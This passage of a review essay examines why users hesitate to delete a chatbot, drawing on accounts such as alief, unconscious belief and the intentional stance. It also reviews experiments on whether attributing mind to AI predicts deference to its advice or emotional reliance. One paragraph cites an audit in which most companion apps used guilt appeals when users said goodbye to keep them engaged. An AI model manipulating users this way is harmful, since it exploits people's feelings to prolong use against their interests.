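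In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) describes a mental state called an alief, which can persist even when people are paying full attention. In an alief, a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act are linked by association, so something in a person's surroundings or thoughts activates all three together. One of her examples is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but the sight of the drop still frightens some of them and makes them want to retreat. The woman's alief might be something like "Friend! About to get hurt! Stop!"

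Gendler argues that an alief isn't a form of doubt. Someone who shrieks at a monster in a film doesn't leave the cinema relieved that it stayed on the screen. Similarly, if the woman's reluctance is an alief, she shouldn't feel relieved that Robin didn't suffer when she deleted it. If she does, she probably had some doubt about whether it could suffer.

Gendler also distinguishes alief from imagination, and an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues supports the distinction. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled the bottles themselves. One label read "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink something sweetened with sugar from the second bottle, even though its label would, if anything, lead them to imagine that it contained no poison. The word "cyanide" was apparently enough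 to put them off. If aliefs about chatbots work the same way, a notice on the deletion screen reading "Robin is not a person and cannot feel pain" could make the woman more reluctant to delete Robin, because it would bring pain to mind.

If the stakes were high, the woman would probably delete Robin but still feel reluctant. Gendler contrasts alief with what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief, an attitude people can throw off when circumstances change. Price's example is people who avoid walking under ladders but go straight under one, without qualms, when they are late for a train. Gendler doubts that people can throw off an alief this way. If she had to cross a glass bridge over a chasm to save her child, she would be certain that it was safe and would cross it, but she would still shudder.

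*Against Alief* questions whether psychology needs this new category. If the people in Rozin's experiment represented the claim that the bottle contained cyanide, their state looks like an ordinary belief. Beliefs also come with feelings and a readiness to act. Someone who believed there was a tiger in her bed would be afraid and ready to run. But if the people in the experiment only had a string of associations, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", it is unclear what they were supposed to avoid. Likewise, "friend, hurt, stop" doesn't specify that deleting Robin would cause the hurt.

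Gendler's best defence is that beliefs and aliefs change for different reasons. People normally give up a belief when they learn it is false, but an alief can survive that discovery and fade only as new associations form. The woman might lose her reluctance by deleting a dozen chatbots, but not by reading about how they work. *Alief or belief?* suggests deciding case by case, since someone with a phobia of heights may need a different explanation from someone who merely hesitates on a glass platform. Similarly, two users may hesitate over the same button for different reasons.

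### An unconscious belief

In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) argues that implicit biases come from unconscious beliefs that are structured like sentences. This proposal fits the phrase "hidden belief" better than the other explanations do. A belief is a claim that someone takes to be true, and she can combine it with other beliefs to reach a conclusion. For example, someone who believes that where there is smoke there is fire will infer a fire when she sees smoke. An association only brings something to mind, so someone who associates 10pm with beer merely thinks of beer when she notices the time.

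Mandelbaum uses this difference as a test. If a bell makes someone hungry because she has often heard it before meals, good arguments won't break the association. She will lose it only if the bell keeps ringing without food, or if she learns to connect the bell with something unpleasant. So an implicit attitude that does respond to argument can't be a mere association.

Suppose the woman unconsciously believes that Robin would be aware of its deletion and suffer. She then learns that the software does nothing between her messages and that no message will tell it about the deletion. Her hesitation should shrink, because she can infer that Robin would never know. If she merely associates Robin with a friend, this information should make little difference.

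But a successful argument wouldn't prove that she had held a belief. Alex Madva argues that associations can also form and change rapidly, and Neil Levy argues that implicit attitudes may be structured like sentences without being beliefs (both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias*). Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that if such interventions work, both the associative view and its recent rival are false.

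Evidence about negation is probably the biggest problem for the belief view. *Implicit attitudes and awareness* mentions research, discussed by Levy, in which a statement and its negation affected implicit attitudes equally. Rozin's participants also reacted to "not poison" somewhat as if it said "poison". Someone who believes a statement doesn't normally treat it like its opposite. Mandelbaum replies that implicit attitudes can respond to negation. He also cites evidence that people's implicit attitudes change when researchers merely ask them to suppose something, which would be hard to explain if those attitudes had no sentence-like structure at all.

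If the woman does have an unconscious belief, she may still be able to find out about it. In *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, Berger distinguishes two ways of being aware of one's own attitudes. If someone asks where your father lives, the answer comes to mind. But you might not realize that you blame him for all your problems until a psychiatrist tells you and you think about how you have behaved. Berger proposes that people can be aware of implicit attitudes only in the second way, through inference or observation.

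The woman might similarly conclude, "I suppose I must think it can be hurt, since I couldn't press the button." But she could be wrong, because habit or an alief might have stopped her instead. A researcher who asked her to reflect on her behaviour could lead her to form this theory about herself, then mistake it for a belief she already held.

### Predicting what Robin will do

The woman may talk about Robin's mind simply because this helps her predict what it will write. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. Chess players do this when they assume that a computer wants to win and will therefore protect its queen. Likewise, if the woman thinks "Robin will want to know about the interview"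 and expects its next message to ask about it, she will probably be right.

Realists about belief, such as Jerry Fodor, would object that a system can behave just as the intentional stance predicts and still have no beliefs. Dennett answered that the stance works because it identifies real patterns that people would miss if they described the system only as a mechanism. But this dispute over whether Robin has beliefs doesn't explain why the woman hesitates. The stance gives her no obvious reason to spare Robin, since people can predict a chess computer's moves from its "desire" to win and still switch it off without regret.

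The stance could still contribute to her hesitation if she expects Robin to send a pleading message and doesn't want to read it. If so, she should have no trouble deleting Robin once she knows no message will appear. When asked, she should be able to explain that she was thinking about what Robin would write, not how it would feel.

Researchers can also take the intentional stance towards the woman herself. On Dennett's view, to have a belief is roughly to behave in ways that people can usefully explain by attributing that belief. If researchers predict her actions best by assuming she thinks Robin can be hurt, this counts in favour of saying that she believes it, even though she denies it. But they would better predict what she would say in an argument with a friend by assuming she thinks the opposite.

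### Between believing and not believing

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that when people's actions contradict what they say they believe, it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer about whether they believe it. On this view, believing something means having a cluster of tendencies in what one says, does, feels and infers, and a person may have only some of them. Schwitzgebel compares this to a computer that is reliable except after a print job. Saying when it crashes is more helpful than calling it simply stable or unstable, which would be misleading.

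One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ben, who reads an email saying the bridge on his way to work is closed. He understands it and plans another route, but drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the day after. Another example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a black student says something insightful than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel describes both as in between believing and not believing.

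Whether this also describes Robin's user depends on what else she does. She might feel guilty when she skips an evening, tell a friend not to be rude to Robin, and choose her words to avoid upsetting it. The more often she behaves like this, the less accurate it is to say simply that she doesn't believe Robin has feelings. If she hesitates only at the deletion screen, there is little reason to say she is in between believing and not believing it.

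Aaron Zimmerman would object that belief belongs to the part of us that responds to evidence and argument, and that nobody would try to persuade Ben that the bridge is closed, because he already knows. Gendler also ties belief to evidence, and would say that Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that Ben could reasonably scold himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. He also thinks the contrast between rational beliefs and blind habits is exaggerated. Someone who starts using a new car park may turn the right way after work without thinking, while people often defend their considered political opinions against good evidence.

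Alternatively, the woman's belief might change with the situation, so that she believes in Robin's feelings at night but not during the day. This would fit the survey in which a third of people said they had believed in their chatbot's consciousness at some point. But Schwitzgebel points out that people can have both reactions at once. The woman might think "this is only a program" while her finger stays above the button, and a theory of changing beliefs can't easily explain that.

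The in-between account describes the woman but doesn't explain why she hesitates, so it is compatible with several of the other explanations. Schwitzgebel defends it partly on practical grounds, because it draws attention to how far a sincere judgement can fail to influence the rest of a person's life. It predicts that different tests may give different answers, but little about the result of any one test.

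### Observations that would tell them apart

The table shows what each account suggests would happen if the woman learned how the software handles deletion, had an urgent reason to delete Robin, saw a reminder that it is only a program, or thought about why she had stopped.

| Account | New facts | High stakes | Reminder | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Matter only if they change the story | She drops the pretence | Tells her nothing new | "It was like ending a story" |
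| Habit | Make no direct difference | She pays attention and stops hesitating | Works briefly | She doesn't know why she stopped |
| Alief | Make little difference | She deletes Robin but still feels reluctant | Fails or backfires | "I know it's silly" |
| Unconscious belief | Reduce her hesitation if they imply that Robin won't suffer | She weighs Robin's suffering against the reason | Works if it gives her a reason | She denies the belief or infers it from her behaviour |
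| Intentional stance | Matter if they change what she expects Robin to write | She has no reason to hesitate | Makes little difference | "It's a way of predicting what it will say" |
| In-between belief | Change some reactions and not others | Depend on which tendencies she has | Changes some reactions and not others | She finds it hard to say yes or no |

Before comparing these accounts, researchers would have to rule out that she is just sad to lose something familiar, as people are when they throw away an old diary. They could let some users choose whether to delete the chatbot, and others whether to lock it away where nobody could ever talk to it again. Both groups would lose the same thing, so if users hesitated more over deletion, they would seem to care what happens to the chatbot, at least as a character.

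High stakes would help to separate pretence from alief. Suppose the woman learned that the app was leaking her bank details and that she could stop it only by deleting Robin. She would probably delete Robin at once whether she had been pretending or had an alief, so researchers would have to ask how she felt or look for signs of distress. If she felt no reluctance, she had probably been pretending. If she felt terrible, that would fit an alief better, but it would also fit an unconscious belief that she had overridden.

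New facts could help separate an unconscious belief from an association, if they bear on whether Robin would suffer and don't make it seem less like a friend. Learning that the software never registers its own deletion would qualify. Watching Robin produce nonsense would not, because that could weaken an association as well as a belief. Even with suitable facts, only a change in the user's response would be informative, because people sometimes hold on to conscious beliefs despite good evidence and might do the same with unconscious ones.

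Researchers could also change what the woman sees. Gendler says she might need to close her eyes to cross a glass bridge, because this would remove the sight that activates the alief. Similarly, researchers could show the woman a settings page that lists Robin only as an account number, with no name, picture or farewell message. If she knew the number was Robin's and deleted it without hesitating, a hidden belief would be a poor explanation for her earlier reluctance. Someone who believed deletion would hurt Robin would have the same reason to hesitate whatever the page looked like.

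## Does either kind of measure predict overtrust and deference?

Researchers often warn that people who see a mind in an AI system will rely on it too much. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the cautious warning that attributing mental states to AI "might foster overreliance" on its advice. Yan and colleagues state the link as fact in the first line of their paper on mind attribution in messages. For factual advice, the evidence supports only part of the claim. People who think a chatbot is intelligent follow its advice more often, but people who think it is conscious or has feelings do not.

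### Counting changed answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A user can say she trusts a chatbot and then ignore its advice, or distrust it and follow its advice because she has no time to check. To measure deference, researchers often have people answer a question, show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. Only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagree are informative. If a participant disagrees with the chatbot on 15 questions and switches to its answer on 9 of them, her switching rate is 60%.

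The switching rate doesn't show whether she was wise to switch. If a question has only two possible answers, one side must be right whenever they disagree, which gives four possible results:

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She switches** | She corrects a mistake | She gives up a right answer |
| **She keeps her answer** | She misses a correction | She avoids the AI's mistake |

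Giving up a right answer isn't proof of overtrust, because good advice is sometimes wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of questions right, a user gets 60% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the chatbot is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

She would do best to switch every time, although she would give up a right answer in about one disagreement in seven. If the chatbot got only 40% of questions right, the same formula shows that it would be right in 31% of disagreements, and switching every time would be overtrust. Researchers therefore need to know how accurate both the advice and the user are before they can call deference excessive.

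*Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that chat logs record what users say next but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. For example, a user who writes "thanks, that makes sense" may still book a different flight from the one the AI suggested.

### Advice from ChatGPT

Colombatto and colleagues measured mind attribution and deference in their 410 US participants. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT, and they could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

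The advice contradicted participants on 39% of questions, or about 15 of the 40, and they switched their answers on 58% of those. Those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT switched slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in switching. The p-value of 0.043 is hard to interpret because the researchers had planned to test 200 people but recruited more when the first results were inconclusive. In a Bayesian analysis, it remained unclear whether there was a weak negative correlation or none, but the data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

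Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, meaning capacities such as memory and reasoning, switched more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched less often. The evidence for the link with intelligence is strong, but the link is moderate. In the published model, a participant who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 25 points higher, a typical difference between people, would switch on about 8% more of the disagreements. Switching rates typically varied by more than 35 percentage points. The link with experience only just reached significance in the main analysis (p = 0.042), but an analysis of individual questions clearly supported it.

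These opposite relationships could explain why consciousness ratings predicted so little. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to attribute both more intelligence and more experience to it, so the effects of the two may have cancelled out. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants why they rejected advice.

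Participants who often used social AI apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less often. Frequent users of voice assistants such as Siri took ChatGPT's advice more often but didn't attribute more consciousness to it. If seeing a mind in AI generally made people rely on it more, the users of social apps should have been the most deferential.

The experiment shows much less about overtrust, because ChatGPT's advice was almost exactly as accurate as the participants. They were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. When the two disagreed, each was therefore right in about half of cases, so a participant who deferred completely, switching every time, could expect the same final score as one who never switched. Average accuracy after the advice was 63.1%, almost unchanged.

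Participants who received more accurate advice did not switch significantly more often. People also did not switch less in the second half of the task, although they had seen plenty of bad advice by then. This isn't necessarily blind trust, because the procedure didn't include telling participants the right answers. Someone who doesn't know the population of Colombia is unlikely to notice that the advice about it is wrong.

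### Why ratings predict other ratings

At the end, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the task and in general. The correlations differ depending on whether trust is something people state or something they do:

| | Consciousness ratings | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated trust in general** | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| **Stated trust on the task** | 0.11 | 0.58 |
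| **Switching** | −0.10 | |

People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more, but they didn't follow its advice more often. Asking only about general trust would not have shown this difference. Among people who reported the same level of general trust, those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT switched to its advice less often. A standard calculation from the published figures puts this correlation at −0.23.

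Ratings predict other ratings partly because people give them in the same way. A participant who tends to use the upper half of a scale will do so for both consciousness and trust, but this habit won't make her change her mind on a question about Colombia. A favourable impression of a model can also raise both ratings. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. A model's warmth and its ability to understand the user's perspective predicted both how humanlike people found it and how much they trusted it. Its competence predicted trust but not humanlikeness. If a warm chatbot gets higher ratings for both, the two ratings will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

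In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks tested the related idea that people meeting a humanoid robot for the first time judge its mind, morality and trustworthiness together, as a shorthand. The first of three studies confirmed that these judgements occur together, but the evidence as a whole was mixed.

The content of the question also matters. General trust covers everything a person might ask ChatGPT, including how to comfort a friend, where a capacity for feeling could seem useful. The task concerned only population figures. Stated trust on the task was less closely related to consciousness ratings than general trust was (0.11, compared with 0.25). Participants gave both trust ratings on the same kind of scale, so shared format can't be the whole explanation.

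Questionnaires may predict behaviour when they ask about trust on the specific task, since that measure accounted for about a third of the variation in switching. But every participant answered that question after the task, and someone who remembered changing most of her answers may have concluded that she must trust ChatGPT. Researchers would have to ask about trust before the task to find out whether it predicts deference. *Can I get a second opinion?*, a thesis on automated help with medical screening, also gives reason for caution, because users' characteristics predicted their attitudes of trust but not whether they used the automation.

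### Machines, tools and companions

If mind attribution causes deference, making people attribute more mind to a chatbot should make them defer to it more. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using their videos that present language models as machines, tools or companions. They recruited 604 new participants, again adults in the United States, who used language models at most about twice a week. A quarter of them watched no video.

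Participants answered eight difficult questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer and an explanation of about 100 words from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there.

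As in the first experiment, people who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models. But they agreed with Theta about as often as everyone else:

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |

Participants saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so some who agreed with it might have chosen the same answer anyway rather than switched. But the researchers decided at random which of Theta's answers would be right, so Theta had an even chance of supporting whatever a participant would have answered alone. If everyone had ignored Theta, agreement would have been about 50%. A rate of 75% implies that people followed Theta in about half the cases where it contradicted the answer they would have given alone, assuming they kept their answer whenever it agreed. That is close to the 58% in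 the experiment with ChatGPT.

Unlike the quiz about countries, this experiment does show a form of overtrust. Theta's answers were no more accurate than a coin toss, yet they heavily influenced participants. Participants were right on 67% of questions when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong, an average of about 46%, compared with the 50% they would have got by copying every answer. But they had no way of knowing how inaccurate Theta was, and most chatbots they had used were probably much better, so their trust, though too high for Theta, may have been reasonable for a language model they knew nothing about.

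The machine video specifically lowered agreement with answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Participants in all groups agreed less with these answers (62%, compared with 85% for consistent ones), but the figure was 57% among those who had watched the machine video. Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. Vigilance didn't help in this experiment because Theta was right just as often when it contradicted itself, and participants got 45% of questions right in both cases. Vigilance might help more with real chatbots if their contradictions are a sign of mistakes.

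The results from the two videos cast doubt on the idea that mind attribution drives deference. The companion video changed what people thought about AI minds but not how often they agreed with Theta. The machine video made people warier of bad explanations, although in the first experiment it had barely changed the mental capacities people attributed to language models. Its effect probably came from something else, such as a better understanding of how a program that predicts words can go wrong.

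In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues also found that participants who rated language models higher on cognitive capacities, such as knowing and reasoning, agreed with Theta more often (p = 0.010). Ratings for capacities the researchers classed as emotional, which included having thoughts and being self-aware, did not predict agreement (p = 0.224). This matches the results for intelligence and experience in the quiz about countries, although the questions, the AI and the measure of deference differed.

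The relationship is small. The coefficient of 0.163 means that one extra point on the seven-point scale multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 1.18. For someone who agrees with Theta 75% of the time, that would raise the rate to about 78%. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by only half a point. Even if those ratings directly caused agreement, a shift of that size should add only about 1.5 percentage points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The video results therefore don't rule out a small effect of attributing intelligence.

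The influence may also run the other way. Half the participants rated language models after using Theta, so those who had found it convincing may have given it credit for knowing things. Using Theta did affect opinions in the companion group, where people who had used it gave average cognitive ratings of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not.

These ratings also may not measure mind attribution at all. The five cognitive capacities in the second experiment included "doing computations", which a calculator can do. A participant may use "knows" to mean only that the model tends to be right. In that case, her rating predicts that she will follow the model's advice because the rating expresses her opinion of its accuracy, which researchers could ask her about directly. Neither experiment tested whether intelligence ratings improve predictions once researchers know how accurate people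 expect the AI to be.

### A more humanlike chatbot

Chatbot makers can also make an AI seem more human through its design, without saying anything about its mind. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested how this affects trust in several countries. They argue that most earlier work relied on unrepresentative samples, correlations or hypothetical situations, and on self-reported attitudes instead of behavior. One of their examples is a study by Cohn and colleagues (2024) of how humanlike cues affect trust in language models.

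In one study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. Afterward, 75% rated the chatbot on the "conscious" side of the midpoint of a five-point scale. But when the researchers asked them to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The rating scale may have prompted people to give an opinion on something they hadn't been thinking about, or they may have taken "conscious" to mean "attentive".

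The researchers used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot, which they tested on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most humanlike version had a name, such as Alex, and a picture of a human face. It wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly questions. The least humanlike version had a picture of a robot and used a neutral, factual tone. The other two combined features of both.

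To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth real money. The participant could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever she sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. If she sent 40 points, the chatbot received 120, and she profited only if it returned more than 40.

People rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 higher than the least humanlike one on the five-point humanlikeness scale, but they sent both versions almost exactly the same number of points (p = 0.969). Further tests showed that any difference in points sent was probably smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. The humanlike design didn't significantly raise stated trust in the whole sample either. It did make people more engaged, and they sent the chatbot more messages.

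The design didn't change how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was, but it raised most of the other ratings, such as those for feelings and empathy. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people's opinion of the chatbot's abilities didn't change. This fits the finding that people follow advice from a chatbot they consider intelligent. But the researchers didn't vary perceived intelligence, so they couldn't test whether raising it would increase trust.

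The game also measures trust in the chatbot's generosity, whereas the two quizzes measure trust in its knowledge. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to send nothing, however human it seems. Someone could reasonably send no points and still accept everything the chatbot says about nutrition. Sending points would be overtrust only if the chatbot usually returned less than people had sent.

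Results varied between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike design increased stated trust, while in Japan one of the mixed versions reduced it. The researchers stress that these comparisons are exploratory. With about 100 participants per version in each country, the study could detect only fairly large effects. It also made 108 comparisons (three versions against the least humanlike one, on six outcomes, in six countries), so chance alone would produce about five significant results. These differences justify further research, but they don't yet show that Brazilians are more at risk than Japanese people.

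### Matters of taste

Mind attribution may matter more when there is no right answer. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion could be more relevant than intelligence when people take advice about relationships or mental health. Someone who wants to know whether to forgive her sister may prefer an adviser she thinks understands hurt feelings.

*Mind in the Machine* (Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of decision with 49 students and the small robot Cozmo. In one task, students chose between colours or designs for the same item of clothing. In the other, they judged which of two price tags had the bigger discount. Cozmo disagreed with them on seven of the ten choices in each task, and they could then change their minds. The researchers varied how much agency and experience the robot displayed.

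Students changed their choice of clothes more often when Cozmo displayed more experience, as the researchers had predicted, but there was no significant effect on their choice of discounts. This is weak evidence that apparent feelings make a machine more persuasive about matters of taste. The published test statistic fits a sample of 32, not 49. The effect on clothes also disappeared when the researchers took into account what 34 of the students had expected of robots beforehand. In that analysis, students instead changed their choice of discounts more often when Cozmo displayed high agency and low experience.

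That second result resembles the pattern for ChatGPT, but the attempt to vary agency had failed. Students who met the high-agency robot didn't attribute significantly more agency to it than the others did. The 34 students had already expected robots to have a lot of agency (6.7 out of 10, versus 3.3 for experience). Changing one's mind about a shirt is also deference without overtrust, since nobody can say that Cozmo was wrong about the colour.

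Lefkeli and colleagues also noticed that students protested and argued with Cozmo, then gave it low ratings for mind. They concluded that people had perceived a mind but were reluctant to admit it. However, people also argue with satnavs and with referees on television. To support their conclusion, the researchers would have needed to show that the students who argued most also gave some other sign of an unreported belief, or deferred to Cozmo more than their ratings would predict.

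### The missing test of indirect measures

No published study appears to have tested whether an indirect measure of mind attribution predicts how far people rely on an AI system. All the evidence on mind attribution and deference comes from questionnaires, or from experiments that change a machine's design or how people think of it. Claims that unconscious beliefs about AI minds cause overtrust therefore have no direct support so far.

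The quiz-show experiment with the robot Robovie came closest to answering this question. In their abstract, Złotowski and colleagues link people's social treatment of the robot to implicit anthropomorphism, but their priming task showed no such link. Even if it had, the link would have concerned only how generously students rated Robovie, not whether they would have taken its advice.

Other researchers have used indirect measures to study trust in machines, but they measured attitudes instead of mind attribution. In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied how implicit attitudes toward automation affect trust in an automated system. They concluded that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and that researchers may need both implicit and explicit measures to explain that trust.

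Volante, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, gave people an IAT about trusting robots and humans before they worked with robots that were either reliable or unreliable. The IAT showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human. In the last round, participants chose which robot they preferred, but the conference abstract doesn't report whether IAT scores predicted that choice. Stated trust depended on how reliable the robot had been, and the researchers concluded that reliability remains a dominant influence on trust.

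Applying Yan and colleagues' message-labelling measure to real users could, in principle, provide the missing evidence for chatbots. Researchers could count how often each user treats a chatbot as having a mind and compare that with how often she accepts its wrong answers. They would have to exclude questions such as "What do you think?" from the first count, because a user who often asks for advice has more opportunities to follow it, whatever she believes.

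Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-report, and suggest that implicit behavioural markers may reveal more nuanced attitudes. But an indirect measure would have to predict switching better than intelligence ratings and a simple question about trust already do. Indirect measures' correlations with behaviour have averaged below 0.3 in other fields, so this is a demanding standard.

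The indirect measure would also need to target the relevant mental capacities. The results for stated attributions suggest that a test of hidden associations between chatbots and feelings probably wouldn't predict deference on factual questions, unless unspoken attributions affect people differently from the ones they report.

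## Does either kind of measure predict emotional reliance?

Emotional reliance means depending on a system for comfort, company or help managing one's feelings. Mind attribution could well matter more here than for factual advice, because a user may want a chatbot to care before she tells it about her divorce. So far, questionnaires about AI minds have predicted how warmly people feel towards a chatbot much better than how much they depend on it. Researchers have barely tried indirect measures.

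### What counts as reliance

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may depend on it or may simply enjoy it. The most direct way to find out is a dependence questionnaire. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts one about dependence on other people. Respondents rate five statements from 1 to 5, including "I always need the chatbot to be available" and "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". These strong statements suit severe cases, but most people reject them. Participants scored an average of 1.45 after a week of using ChatGPT.

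Hours of use are easy to record, but they partly reflect how a company designs its app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics such as guilt appeals when users said goodbye. These tactics increased engagement. A user who stays ten more minutes because the chatbot sounded hurt may not rely on it more than she did before.

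Researchers can also look at what happens when access ends. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) asked people four weeks after the experiment whether they had kept using the chatbot.

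Another sign of reliance is displacement, when time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Fang and colleagues asked participants how many relatives and friends they had recently seen or heard from. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users of the companion platform Character.AI how much time they spent with other people in person. The signs of reliance don't always occur together. A housebound user might chat for hours without spending any less time with people, and someone who chats for ten minutes a day might be distraught if the company withdrew her chatbot.

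### A month with ChatGPT

In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, 981 people in the United States used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that expressed feelings and responded to the user's emotions. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

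Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and in touch with fewer people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

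People who used the engaging voice ended up about 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, once the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. The engaging voice should have produced the most dependence if a more humanlike design made people see a mind in the chatbot and therefore depend on it. The published tables suggest that this analysis counted each participant five times, which would make the result look more certain than it is. However, another analysis in the paper, with margins of error about twice as wide, also found less dependence with the engaging voice. The adjustment for time is a more serious problem. People talked to the engaging voice for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so the adjustment removed any dependence that arose because the voice kept people talking.

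At the end of the month, participants also rated how they saw ChatGPT. The table shows how much higher their dependence was for each extra point on some of these ratings. The model accounted for more than forty other factors, including dependence after the first week.

| Rating of ChatGPT | Difference in dependence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Is affected by and shares the user's emotions | 0.04 | 0.02 |
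| Seems like a friend | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Conscious | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Lifelike | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Intelligent | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Humanlike | −0.02 | 0.03 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the one for consciousness narrowly missed significance. If the figures refer to the original rating scales, someone who moved four points, from "unconscious" to "conscious", would score only 0.16 points higher on dependence. The effect is small, but the figures for consciousness and friendship are identical after rounding, so they don't show that consciousness matters less.

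The model may also underestimate the importance of mind attribution as a whole. People who rate ChatGPT as conscious often rate it as lifelike and humanlike too, and the estimate for each rating reflects only what the other ratings don't explain. Fang and colleagues could have combined the mind-related ratings and tested them together. They present these results as hypotheses for future studies because they didn't control how people saw ChatGPT.

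Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika users that fits the result for emotions. Dependent users often saw the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they had to attend to. They could describe what they thought Replika needed, so their dependence doesn't require an unconscious belief.

### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano did have a comparison group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 completed the study. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered a 22-item anthropomorphism questionnaire about either Replika or the games, covering feelings, consciousness, agency and humanlikeness.

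The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (how satisfied people were with their friendships and social life) or the effects they reported on their relationships. Replika was also no more habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the experiment, 14 of the 65 respondents in the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the games group.

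Guingrich and Graziano then looked at differences within the Replika group. People who began with a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40). Those who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger effect, good or bad, on their social interactions and relationships (0.52). The researchers tested whether anthropomorphism was a mediator, meaning a step through which the desire for connection leads to social effects. In their model,

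indirect effect = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16,

where 0.54 is the link from desire to anthropomorphism and 0.30 the link from anthropomorphism to reported effects. This indirect path accounted for about 57% of the total relationship, and the remaining direct link was not significant.

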